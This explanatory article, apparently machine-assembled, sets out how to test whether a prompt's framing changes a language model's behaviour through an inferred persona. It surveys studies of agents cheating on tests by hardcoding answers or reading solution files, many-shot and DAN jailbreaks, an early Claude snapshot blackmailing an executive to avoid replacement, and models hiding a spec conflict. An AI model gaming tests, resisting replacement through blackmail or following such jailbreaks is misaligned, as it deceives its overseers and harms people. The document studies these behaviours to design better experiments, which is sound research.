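# How to test whether a prompt's framing changes a language model's behaviour through the character it infers

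## Framing effects and the idea that a prompt reveals a character

A framing effect occurs when presenting the same task differently changes a language model's behaviour. People who deploy these models often add remarks that are not part of the task, such as praise, threats or expressions of trust, and some of those remarks change what the model does. One proposed explanation is that the model treats a remark as evidence about which character it is portraying and then acts as that character would, but other explanations don't involve a character.

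Such remarks usually sit in the system prompt, the block of instructions that whoever deploys a model places before the conversation. Threats are popular there. One public collection of prompts, with more than 13,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, includes warnings that a better model will replace the agent if it fails. *Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) compared that style with a trusting system prompt and with no motivational prompt, giving Claude Sonnet 4 nine real debugging scenarios five times in each condition. The agent took an average of 48.0 investigative steps per run under the trusting prompt, against 27.6 with no motivational prompt. Under the threatening prompt it took 30.8, which was not a statistically significant increase over no motivational prompt. The trusting prompt also contained a five-step debugging method, which may well have led the agent to take more steps whatever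 the tone.

Much smaller changes of wording can matter too. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tasks that give AI agents an opportunity to cheat. One chess prompt asked agents to beat the best current chess algorithms. Cheating fell sharply when one sentence was changed so that the prompt asked for a demonstration of chess ability against other players. Here again the new sentence changed more than the tone, because an agent told to beat the best chess programs might reasonably suppose that it may consult one.

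### From text prediction to the Assistant

Every chat model starts as a base model, which developers train only to predict how a text continues. Predicting well takes more than grammar. In an example from Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a model must follow the plot of a detective novel to name the murderer at the end. Knowing who is writing also helps. Understanding AI gave 143 words of a recent article by Timothy B. Lee, one of its writers, to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the model identified Lee as the author, although the article was newer than the model.

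A base model makes a poor assistant. Asked about the capital of France, it may simply produce more questions about capitals, because such lists are common in its training text. The early fix was to format the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and stop where the Assistant's reply should begin, so that the most likely continuation was an answer. Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model, makes this behaviour more reliable. Developers train the model on sample conversations, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank responses. The Assistant is a character, distinct from the chat model that writes its turns.

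### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic, which develops Claude, built a theory on that distinction in *The Persona Selection Model*. They define a persona as a character with traits, goals and habits that a model can portray in text. In their account, during pre-training, the initial phase of text prediction, the model learns to portray many personas and to expect some more than others, which gives it a probability distribution over them. Post-training then shifts this distribution. Each training example pairs an input with a response, and versions of the Assistant that would have responded that way become more probable while the others become less so.

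Training still produces a distribution of characters rather than a single fixed one, so the text in a prompt can shift that distribution again. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks this way. An attacker fills the prompt with examples of the Assistant agreeing to harmful requests, which become overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant agrees to everything. By the same reasoning, a suspicious system prompt could be weak evidence that the Assistant is someone who deserves suspicion.

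The theory draws on earlier work, as its proponents acknowledge. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposed treating a chatbot's apparent deception and apparent self-awareness as role play, so that people could use everyday psychological words without ascribing human characteristics to the model.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. If the model is a neutral simulator, like an operating system, then every goal in its output belongs to a persona, and an observer who understood the Assistant would understand the whole system. But the model might instead have alien goals of its own and wear the Assistant as a mask, a view called the "masked shoggoth". Or post-training might build a simple routing mechanism that picks whichever persona keeps users engaged, even though no persona has that aim.

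One of their experiments counts against the purest form of the simulator view. They wrote a user's message that offered one task the Assistant likes and one it dislikes, with a coin flip to decide, and cut the text off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many variants of the experiment, its base model typically gave the two outcomes near-even odds. Because the unfinished turn was the user's, the Assistant's preferences had apparently affected text that the Assistant was not writing. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary for general readers, adds that longer and more intensive post-training may make future models less persona-like.

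Newer evidence complicates the idea of separate personas. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers further trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful character begins to give subtly harmful advice after an insult. The trained Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none in which the user stayed polite. No story contained an AI, so on a strict reading of the theory the stories were no evidence about the Assistant, and the researchers note that the result may conflict with the theory. The Assistant also picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it. Similar personas seem to share traits, so any list of separate candidates is a simplification.

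### Inferring a character and being told to play one

A prompt can assign a character explicitly or imply one. In December 2022, ChatGPT users found that they could get forbidden content by telling it to pretend to be "DAN" (short for "do anything now"), a chatbot free of the usual rules. In February 2024, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that they disliked its new name, SupremacyAGI, and the legal duty to worship it, and asked whether they could still call it Copilot. The user didn't ask it to play a role, but the question presupposed a tyrannical character, and Copilot replied as that character, demanding obedience. This seems to have been persona inference, in which a model uses its context as evidence about which persona it is portraying. A suspicious system prompt doesn't name a character either, so if it acts through a persona, the model must have inferred one.

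Experimenters can describe a character in the prompt without giving any instructions about the output. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a study of code generation, did this by using biographies of two engineers and a research librarian as system prompts. The reasoning was that a model may simply react to the keyword in a bare label such as "you are a librarian", but can respond to a full biography only by working out how such a person would behave. One engineer's biography still mentioned that his code tended to be short, and the researchers treated this style cue as a confound.

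Inferred characters also seem to be less stable than written ones. In the simulated story worlds of *ANIMASK* (2026), models with a written persona kept to it throughout a story. Without one, the same models inferred a character from the world and the earlier scenes, then drifted away from it as the transcript grew.

Some evidence suggests that an assigned character is a surface performance, but it doesn't show that an inferred one goes deeper. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Qwen 3 32B was told to act as an instructor but still acknowledged, when asked, that it was role-playing. It stopped saying so plainly only after the researchers altered its internal activations to push it away from the Assistant.

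An inferred persona may change a model's behaviour without changing what the model represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models portray historical figures such as Darwin. They used truth probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to check whether the figure's outdated beliefs had begun to register as true. A system prompt that named the figure changed what the model said but had little effect on the probe readings. The result was similar when the prompt gave only biographical questions and answers, from which the model had to infer the figure's identity.

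### A coding agent under suspicion

Suppose a coding agent must repair a faulty function so that it passes a set of automatic tests. The repair is hard, but the agent can take a shortcut by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, which passes the tests without fixing the fault. Some runs use a trusting system prompt ("We trust you to do this work honestly") and others use a suspicious one ("We do not trust you to do this work honestly"). Everything else stays the same, and the experimenter measures the share of runs with each prompt in which the agent takes the shortcut.

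Cheating on this sort of work is common enough to study. Phan and colleagues found that nine current agents had overall cheating rates from 11% to 78%. On their software task, where cheating meant looking for an existing fix, the rates ranged from 0% to 68%.

To see what the persona account predicts, allow the model only two candidates for the Assistant, a careful engineer and a corner-cutter. The prediction then takes one line:

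p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) p(c | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the behaviour (cheating) and c is a persona. The vertical bar means "given", so p(y | x) is the probability of cheating given the prompt, p(y | c) is how often persona c cheats, and p(c | x) is the weight the model gives to persona c given the prompt. The sign Σ_c means that the products p(y | c) p(c | x) are added up over all personas.

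In a hypothetical example, the corner-cutter has a probability of 5% before any notice about trust, and the careful engineer has 95%. The corner-cutter cheats 60% of the time and the careful engineer 10%. In 1,000 runs, the corner-cutter would cheat in 30 of its 50 and the careful engineer in 95 of its 950, for a total of 125 runs with cheating, or 12.5%.

If people are three times as likely to write the suspicious notice to a corner-cutter as to a careful engineer, the notice has a likelihood ratio of three. This ratio measures the notice's diagnosticity, meaning how strongly the text favours one persona over the other. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with evidence, adding the notice multiplies the odds on the corner-cutter by three. They rise from 50:950 to 150:950, a probability of 150/1,100, or 13.6%. The cheating rate becomes 0.136 × 60% + 0.864 × 10%,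 or 16.8%. The table also includes a trusting notice of equal strength in the opposite direction.

| System prompt | Likelihood ratio for the corner-cutter | Probability of the corner-cutter | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting notice | 1/3 | 1.7% | 10.9% |
| No notice | 1 | 5% | 12.5% |
| Suspicious notice | 3 | 13.6% | 16.8% |

The two notices are equally diagnostic, but the suspicious one raises cheating by 4.3 percentage points and the trusting one lowers it by only 1.6. This is because trust cannot bring cheating below the careful engineer's rate of 10%, whereas overwhelming evidence for the corner-cutter could raise it to 60%.

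Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a formula of this kind on real models. They filled Llama 3.1 8B's prompt with up to 128 earlier answers that suited some persona, such as a psychopathic one, then asked whether it would make various statements. Their fitted equation predicted the model's answers on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. In the equation, each further example added less evidence than the one before, so a second suspicious notice would probably not triple the odds again. These results support the arithmetic well, but the test conditions were favourable. The models were small, the equation allowed only for a persona or its absence, and it described average behaviour. Dozens of answers in character are also much more obvious evidence than one distrustful sentence.

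The formula also omits the prompt's direct effect on behaviour. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses an earlier version that includes it, with p(y | c, x) in place of p(y | c). This version allows a prompt to change what a persona does without changing which persona it is. Suppose the suspicious notice leaves the probability of the corner-cutter at 5% but hints that the tests are easy to fool, and the careful engineer's cheating rate rises from 10% to 14.5%. The total is again 16.8%, so the cheating rate alone can't distinguish the two cases.

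Yet they call for different remedies. If the notice works by making a corner-cutter more probable, the operator could add that every agent receives the same notice, whatever its record. The notice would then no longer be evidence about any particular agent, so the likelihood ratio would return to 1 and cheating should fall back to 12.5%. If the notice works as a hint, this addition would leave the hint in place and cheating would stay at 16.8%, so the operator would need to remove the hint or write better tests. Other possible routes, including an implied request, an emotion-like internal state, surface wording and a trained reaction, would each need their own remedy. A general prohibition does not reliably solve the problem. When Phan and colleagues added reminders such as "Don't cheat!" to their tasks, cheating often dropped substantially but did not disappear, and one agent, Gemini 3.8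 Flash, cheated more after a reminder to submit its own work.

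## The rival explanations and what each one predicts

When a suspicious notice makes a coding agent cheat more, persona inference is one of several possible explanations. The model may learn facts about its situation from the notice, or infer what the operator wants. It may recognise a known experiment or a familiar kind of story. The distrust expressed in the notice may activate an emotion-like internal state. The model may also be responding to surface features such as length and vocabulary, or to a cue it learned during post-training to react to in a particular way.

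Persona inference changes how probable each character is given the prompt, p(c | x), while the rival mechanisms mostly change how a given character behaves, p(y | c, x). Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, and they can have opposite effects on behaviour.

### Facts and implied requests

A distrustful notice can contain information that an agent would use whatever its character. "We do not trust you to do this work honestly" suggests that somebody may check the work, which is a reason not to cheat. It also hints that cheating is possible, which could encourage cheating. This information can therefore raise or lower the cheating rate, and a null result may come from two effects that cancel out.

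A model's response to information in a prompt can look like a bias. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) re-ran classic psychology experiments on language models, including one on anchoring, people's tendency to shift an estimate towards a number mentioned beforehand. When OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B could recall the true quantity, the number had no effect on its estimates, but they followed the number almost exactly when the quantity was invented. Bose points out that the number was the only information in the prompt for invented quantities, so relying on it may have been rational.

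*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) found that neither monitoring nor pressure had an effect on cheating that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The study gave five models 20 small Python tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification, so no correct solution could pass all five. Some prompts added that a human auditor would review every file change. Some put the agent under pressure by describing repeated failures or threatening a shutdown. However, two of the five models never cheated, so in 240 of the 600 runs there was no cheating for the auditor notice to prevent.

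*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in text-based puzzles with planted opportunities to cheat, such as a hidden file containing the solution. Prompts that threatened punishment for losing or replacement after a failure made little difference to five models, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under the heavier threats. The threatened penalties were for losing, so the experiment doesn't show what a penalty for cheating would do. Harder puzzles had a clearer effect, raising the cheating rate for most models.

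The same study includes a result that two explanations fit equally well. Three models played ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of earlier games, and once a model had opened the hidden solution file, it almost always opened it again. On the persona account, the model repeats the cheating because its earlier cheating is evidence that this Assistant is a cheat. But the memory also included the file's location, which alone could explain the repetition.

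If the framing works as an implied request, the model infers from it what the operator wants and does that, rather than reacting to a fact about monitoring or penalties. A remark about honesty could suggest that the operator would prefer an honest failure to a dishonest pass, which should reduce cheating. It could also suggest that the operator expects cheating and has set up the task to observe it.

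Ozer and Nti's coding tasks show that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on what the requester seems to want. The prompt asked for a function that followed the specification, but it also made passing every test the condition for acceptance. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen in 69% and DeepSeek in 65%. When Ozer and Nti later added one sentence giving the specification priority over any test that contradicted it, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 runs. Much of the original cheating may have come from models guessing which of two conflicting instructions mattered more.

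That can't be the whole explanation. The three models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of runs but clearly disclosed it in only 27%. An agent that was merely unsure what the user wanted would have had good reason to mention the conflict.

Even asking a question twice can imply a request for a different answer. In another experiment, Ozer and Nti had models choose repeatedly between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. A sentence about being under pressure made the models' measured impatience 2.8 times as high in a fresh conversation and 12.6 times as high after a first round of answers. A user who repeats a question and adds "you are under pressure" presumably expects the answer to change.

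### Recognised experiments and familiar stories

A model's training data may include descriptions of the experiment, or of many situations like it, and the model may produce the outcome those texts describe. A coding agent shown a suspicious notice next to tests that are easy to cheat might recognise the setup as a published test of AI honesty, or continue the scene as a story about a mistreated machine.

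Bose designed a study to separate such recognition from a standing bias. Each experiment ran once with its name in the system prompt and once as a routine task. It also ran in a textbook version and in a version with the same structure but invented content. One experiment tested framing in the psychologists' narrower sense, where people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, with both described as either gains or losses. People pick the sure outcome roughly 50 percentage points more often when they read about gains.

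| Version of the framing task | Effect with no label | Effect with the experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook scenario | 2 points | 62 points |
| Invented scenario | 2 points | 79 points |

The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B, the only model that Bose tested on this task. The pattern was similar in a conformity experiment, where scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the model replied. On the textbook version, gpt-oss-120B never followed them without a label, but did so 83% of the time when the experiment was named. In some replies it stated the correct length before siding with the group. Two Llama models almost never conformed, with or without the label.

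The textbook scenario is famous, yet it produced almost no effect when it was unlabelled. This counts against a simple version of the idea that the model recognised the experiments and played along. The name of the experiment seems to have made the difference, and a name can work as an instruction, since a participant in a "conformity experiment" has a fair idea of what the experimenter hopes to see. As Bose acknowledges, an experiment with deliberately wrong labels would help to separate recognition from an implied request. The study didn't include one, so for now the result could be evidence for either.

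Familiar stories can influence behaviour even when no famous experiment is involved. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games with the same stages, limits and types of action. The agent looked for the source of a disease on an island in one, repaired a corporate IT fault in another, and solved a diamond theft in a mansion in the third. It could read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move around. The study covered three models, ten assigned personas and 1,890 sessions.

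Agents talked most in the disease story, read most in the IT story and ran the most tests in the mansion story. Talking made up 29% of their actions in the disease story and 6% in the IT story. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in these three kinds of action as the assigned persona did. The habits weren't clever adaptations, because in two of the three models, agents that relied more on the favoured action in the disease and mansion stories tended to succeed less often.

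The story overrode the assigned personas, but it may have done so by supplying a character of its own. The agent was a student in the island story, an engineer in the IT department story and a detective in the mansion story, and a model that infers how a detective behaves is still inferring a character. The assigned personas were learning styles such as "careful and systematic", which are less vivid than an occupation. Within a single story, though, the personas mattered a good deal. In the disease game, Llama's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona.

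### Surface wording and trained reactions

The two notices in the coding example differ in more than trust. The suspicious one is two words longer and contains the word "not". If features like these change the cheating rate regardless of what the notice means, the result is a surface effect.

Wang and colleagues came close to testing this when they rewrote one of their personas. The original described someone who preferred learning through "conversation" and "discussion", and agents with this persona talked more than average in every story. The rewrite kept the sociable disposition but used phrases such as "dialogic sense-making". A correlation measure of how consistently the persona affected behaviour across stories fell from 0.22 to 0.01. The specific words clearly mattered, but the new description was also much more obscure, so it may have conveyed the character less well.

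But in a second test, Wang and colleagues replaced the names of the actions with codes such as "ACTION_ALPHA", so that no verb in the menu could match a word in the story. The story habits didn't weaken, and in the disease story the share of talking rose from 31% to 52%. Only 21 sessions used the codes, but they make it unlikely that simple word-matching produced the habits.

Post-training can also teach a model to respond to a particular cue. If developers often rewarded a model for extra caution after an accusation, a suspicious notice might make it refuse the coding task or report every doubt, even if the notice didn't change the character the model was portraying. Training could also teach a less welcome reaction, such as ignoring stern warnings, if the model was rewarded for passing tests despite them.

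There is little direct evidence for this route. The nearest example is Bose's experiment on group favouritism, in which the model had to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups. Developers deliberately train models to refuse some requests, and gpt-oss-120B's refusals varied with the cues in the prompt. With groups named after the painters Klee and Kandinsky, naming the experiment raised refusals from 14.4% to 23.8%. With nonsense group names and an explicit coin flip, naming it lowered refusals from 19.4% to 10.0%. This looks like a trained response to signs of discrimination, which naming the experiment made more prominent in the first case and less plausible in the second.

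But a one-sentence personality description also cut the refusal rate from 23.8% to about 2%, whether it made the model agreeable or disagreeable. The reaction therefore depended partly on whether the model had an assigned identity. Bose did not test a base model, which would have helped to show whether post-training caused the reaction.

### Emotion-like internal states

A suspicious notice might also activate something inside the model that works like fear or desperation and makes the shortcut more likely. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) is the main evidence that such states can affect misconduct. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then recorded its activations as it processed the stories. From these activations they derived a vector, or characteristic direction of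 activity, for each emotion.

The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional vocabulary. Across prompts that differed only in how much of the painkiller Tylenol a user reported taking, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose became more dangerous, and the "calm" vector became less active.

To test whether the vectors affected behaviour, Anthropic used steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. An early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a fictional company. The company's emails showed that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Without steering, the snapshot used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate and steering towards "calm" lowered it. *Do Large Language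 Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports a rate of 72% when steering increased desperation and reduced calm, and 0% when it did the opposite.

The study found the same pattern in coding tasks with impossible requirements, so it is directly relevant to the coding agent. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt and peaked as the model considered cheating. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

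Steering other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model had become less hesitant. An experimenter therefore can't assume that every unpleasant emotion will increase cheating, and a notice that made the model nervous might even reduce it.

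Attempts to repeat the work on other models have given weaker results. *Gemotions*, an unofficial replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, found blackmail in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with added desperation and 82% with added calm. With 100 runs per condition, differences this small could easily be chance. *Under Pressure* (2026) steered two much smaller models on four multiple-choice prompts. A "pressure" vector raised the probability of choosing a shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7% in the larger model but lowered it from 15.8% to 11.8% in the smaller one.

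A successful steering experiment does not show that an ordinary prompt would have the same effect. *The Pain Axis* (2026) found a "pain" direction that became active in conversations where users insulted, dismissed or manipulated the model. Steering along that direction made the model choose harmful options. But without steering, the model never chose the purely harmful option in 560 first choices across 140 such conversations. The state was present but apparently too weak on its own to change the decision. A suspicious notice could likewise activate a "desperate" vector without making the model cheat.

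Goldenberg and Gross also object to calling these states functional emotions. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and they see no such reorganisation in Claude. They argue that Anthropic found representations of emotion concepts, which influence the output as any other feature of the context does. This objection matters for whether models have emotions, but a prompt's framing could still change behaviour by activating an emotion concept that raises the cheating rate.

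### Whether emotion is separate from character

Distrust could activate an emotional state that makes cheating more likely, whichever character the model is portraying. Or the emotion could be part of the portrayal, with the model representing how this Assistant would feel about being distrusted and writing what a person who felt that way would do.

Much of Anthropic's evidence favours the second reading. The vectors came from stories about characters, and they temporarily track a character's emotions when Claude writes a story. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector first became active while the model read the executive's pleading emails, and only later in connection with the assistant's own situation. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance.

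Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, notes that the model in the same research used the same emotion vectors for the Assistant, the user and fictional characters, with no separate set for its own role. The vectors were active both when the Assistant expressed sadness unprompted and when a user had asked it to play a sad character. Williams thinks the vectors may be closer to beliefs about somebody's emotions than to emotions the model has.

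When Anthropic steered the model towards "desperate", it cheated more, but in some cases its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. This fits the first reading better, because we might expect a model performing a desperate character to sound desperate. But a character can also hide desperation, so this is only mild evidence for a separate state.

A more direct test would keep the distressing text the same, change the character and see whether the emotion vectors and the behaviour also change. None of the three main studies that Williams reviews did this. The closest available result concerns preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identified a vector that tracked which tasks a model preferred. When the model took on an evil persona, its choices changed, and so did the vector's readings. Steering Gemma 3 27B along the same vector changed the choices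 of every persona the researchers tried. If emotions work the same way, all characters use the same emotion vectors, and the character determines what activates them.

Instructions can also give a character emotions directly. Ozer and Nti put workplace dilemmas to seven models. The models chose a shortcut in 1 of 700 answers when responding as themselves, and in 64 of 700 when the prompt asked them to assume human-like impulses, including stress and a drive for self-preservation. This increase fits the view that emotions belong to the portrayal, but it could also occur if models take such a prompt as a request to give in to the impulses.

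Even on the second reading, an emotional reaction differs from persona inference. The suspicious notice could make the careful engineer desperate enough to cheat more often without making the corner-cutter any more probable. In that case, telling the agent that every agent receives the notice might not reduce the cheating, because the engineer could still resent it.

### What each route predicts

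Five tests can separate many of these routes. One holds the facts fixed, for example by stating in both prompts who will check the work and what the penalties are. If the effect came only from those facts, it should disappear. Another makes the notice uninformative about the Assistant, for example by presenting it as a standard notice. This should remove an effect of persona inference but leave most of the others in place. It may also weaken an effect of emotion, because a standard notice is less hurtful than a personal accusation, so this test does not clearly separate emotion from persona inference.

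Measuring unrelated traits helps distinguish a change of character from a narrow reaction. A corner-cutter would probably behave differently in other ways, perhaps by hiding mistakes or flattering the user. But an emotion-like state could also affect unrelated traits. According to Williams, Anthropic's researchers found that steering towards "loving" made the model more sycophantic.

A base model should not show reactions learned only in post-training. It could still show most of the other effects if the text sets up an assistant for it to portray. Anthropic found that the emotion vectors come from pre-training, although post-training changes how they activate.

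The last test removes a persona direction, a direction in the model's activations that tracks the character it is portraying. If a framing's effect depends on that character, the effect should then shrink. If the effect doesn't shrink, that is only weak evidence against the persona account, because a model may represent the character in several places. Williams notes that steering with the preference vector altered the model's ordinary choices, but removing it left them essentially unchanged.

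In the table, an asterisk marks each cell where a rival explanation predicts the same result as persona inference. Only persona inference predicts both that the effect will spread to unrelated traits and that it will vanish when the notice is uninformative. The rival with the most similar predictions is emotion as part of a character.

| Route | Persists with the facts fixed? | Vanishes when the notice is uninformative about the Assistant? | Spreads to unrelated traits? | Appears in base models? | Shrinks when a persona direction is removed? |
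|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona inference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Facts about the situation | No | No | No | Yes* | No |
| What the requester wants | Yes* | No | No | Yes, but weakly* | No |
| Recognition of an experiment or story | Yes* | No | Only where the script calls for it | Yes* | Only if the script supplies a character |
| Emotion as a separate state | Yes* | Perhaps partly | Yes* | Yes* | No |
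| Emotion as part of a character | Yes* | Perhaps partly | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* |
| Surface wording | Yes* | No | No | Yes* | No |
| Reaction learned in post-training | Yes* | No | No | No | No |

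## Writing prompts that change the tone and keep the facts fixed

Changing a prompt's tone while keeping its facts fixed is harder than it sounds, because a change of tone usually adds information, often without the experimenter noticing.

Survey researchers know this problem well. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) discusses experiments on whether people are less willing to support a military attack on a democracy. The experimenter describes a hypothetical country and tells some respondents that it is a democracy and others that it is not. But respondents who are told it is a democracy also form different beliefs about other things, such as its wealth and location, and those beliefs might themselves reduce support for an attack.

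A manipulation has information equivalence if it changes beliefs about the feature under study without changing beliefs about the background. Experimenters can help achieve this by stating the background explicitly, for example by telling every respondent how rich the country is, but this fixes only the facts they think to state.

System prompts have the same weakness, because a change meant to vary only the operator's attitude may also affect what the model infers about monitoring, penalties or the quality of the tests.

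### Taking the content out of the tone

An experimenter's first draft of the trusting prompt might be "We trust you to do this work honestly. Take whatever time you need." The first draft of the suspicious prompt might be "We do not trust you to do this work honestly. An engineer will read every change, and we will replace you if you cheat."

The experimenter should first list every fact, instruction and incentive in each draft. The trusting draft gives permission to work slowly. The suspicious draft mentions monitoring and a penalty for cheating, and the words "if you cheat" also hint that cheating is possible. Any of these could change the cheating rate even if the tone had no effect.

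Threats are easy to misclassify because they set the tone and also describe an incentive. They belong on the list of facts to keep fixed. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) varied the threat of replacement as one feature of a scenario, alongside the motivation for the research, the type of activity and the model's autonomy.

Next, each item on the list either goes into every prompt or comes out of all of them. Removing an item is usually cleaner, since a threat of replacement, for example, would sound odd in a trusting prompt. But if the model would otherwise have to guess about something important, such as whether anyone will check the work, stating the answer in every prompt is better.

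Once the other content is gone, the difference in tone can shrink to a single word. The experimenter can then combine each tone with each statement about monitoring:

| Part of the prompt | Version | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Trusting | We trust you will do this work honestly. |
| Tone | Neutral | We cannot say whether you will work honestly. |
| Tone | Suspicious | We doubt you will do this work honestly. |
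| Facts | Monitored | An engineer will read every change you make. |
| Facts | Unmonitored | No one will read the changes you make. |
| Facts | Unstated | (no sentence) |

This gives nine combinations, or cells. Every sentence in the table has eight words, and the suspicious sentence no longer contains "not", which removes two of the surface differences between the original notices.

Testing each tone with each set of facts can reveal an otherwise hidden effect. In a hypothetical example, an agent cheats in 8% of runs when it believes someone will read its changes and in 16% when it believes nobody will. If a neutral prompt doesn't mention monitoring, the agent treats the two possibilities as equally likely and cheats in 12% of runs. A notice with a suspicious tone makes it 90% sure that someone will read its changes, which alone would cut cheating to 8.8%. But the notice also raises cheating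 by 3.2 percentage points in some other way, so the total is still 12%.

| Monitoring | Cheating with neutral notice | Cheating with suspicious notice |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Monitored | 8.0% | 11.2% |
| Unmonitored | 16.0% | 19.2% |

An experimenter who never mentioned monitoring would conclude that suspicion had no effect. When the prompt says whether there is monitoring, the 3.2-point difference appears in both rows. If suspicion worked only by changing beliefs about monitoring, the two columns would instead differ when the prompt didn't mention monitoring and match when it said whether there was any.

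The test works only if the model believes the stated facts. Operators who doubt an agent's honesty usually check its work, so the model may disbelieve a prompt that sounds suspicious but says the work is unmonitored, or take it for a trap. The test is also uninformative if the agent hardly ever cheats on the task. Two of the five models in Ozer and Nti's coding experiment never cheated, and such a model would have the same cheating rate in every column, even if the tone affected it in other ways.

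### Placebos and many wordings

Adding any sentence to a prompt may change behaviour a little, so the experiment also needs a placebo, an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as "The team holds its weekly meeting on Tuesdays." A sentence about where the team keeps its notes would be unsuitable because a coding agent might go and look for them.

Comparing the placebo with no notice measures the effect of extra text. Comparing the neutral notice with the placebo measures the effect of mentioning honesty, which could easily matter more than whether the operator expresses trust or doubt. Any mention of honesty, however friendly, might lead an agent to consider cheating when it otherwise would not have.

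Each cell also needs many wordings. With only one sentence per tone, the experimenter can't distinguish the effect of distrust from that of the word "doubt". Wording can change results. When Wang and colleagues rewrote one of their personas in more obscure language, its consistent effect across stories almost disappeared.

A dozen wordings per cell is a reasonable start. Several people should write them, because one writer may make every suspicious version curt and every trusting version warm and wordy. It helps to pair each suspicious version with a trusting one that has the same length, vocabulary and sentence structure. The experimenter then compares the averages over wordings. If only one or two sentences produce the effect, the experimenter has probably learned about those sentences rather than about suspicion.

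Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, followed several of these steps to test emotional tone. They had GPT-4o write single sentences expressing happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust or anger towards the assistant, without changing the numbers, scope, difficulty or facts of the question that followed. Three open-weight models then answered questions from six benchmarks, which covered subjects including school mathematics, medicine and everyday social situations.

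Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. They varied more on the social questions, where a speaker's feelings might bear on the answer. On the medical questions, going from "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made only a modest further difference. Zhao and colleagues also asked four graduate students to write emotional sentences for 250 medical questions, and the overall pattern was the same as with GPT-4o's sentences. GPT-4o's particular style is therefore unlikely to explain the small effects.

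The researchers compared emotional prompts with the bare question, not with a neutral sentence of equal length. Where accuracy did change, the extra sentence might have been responsible whatever its emotion. The near-zero average may also hide gains and losses that cancel out. The researchers also trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question, and its choices improved accuracy more reliably than fixed emotional prompts did on average.

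These results are limited evidence about cheating, because accuracy studies of this kind, including those on politeness, mostly measure what a model is able to do. A user's anger can't give a model more medical knowledge, but a suspicious notice could affect whether a coding agent takes a shortcut.

### Checking what each version implies

Experimenters are poor judges of what their own prompts imply, because they already know what they meant. Blind readers can do better. Each reader should see one version, without knowing the hypothesis or that other versions exist, and then answer questions about the situation:

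- How likely is it that someone will check the work?
- What will happen to the agent if it cheats, and how easy would cheating be?
- What does the operator want from the agent?
- Is this a real task or a test?
- What sort of agent is this, and how has it behaved before?

Dafoe and colleagues recommend the same kind of check for surveys. If readers of the suspicious version think cheating would be easier, the experimenter should rewrite that version or state in every version how reliable the tests are. The neutral sentence in the table may also need rewriting, since some readers may take "We cannot say" as polite doubt.

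For the last question on the list, unlike the others, the experimenter should record the answers without trying to equalise them. If readers of the suspicious prompt think worse of the agent, the prompt conveys something about the agent's character, which persona inference requires.

The model should answer the same questions, since it may read a prompt differently from people. It should answer them in a separate conversation, because a question about cheating could easily affect how it performs the task. But an investigation of a real incident has shown that the model's answers are weaker evidence than they seem.

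### A fact that the model accepted and ignored

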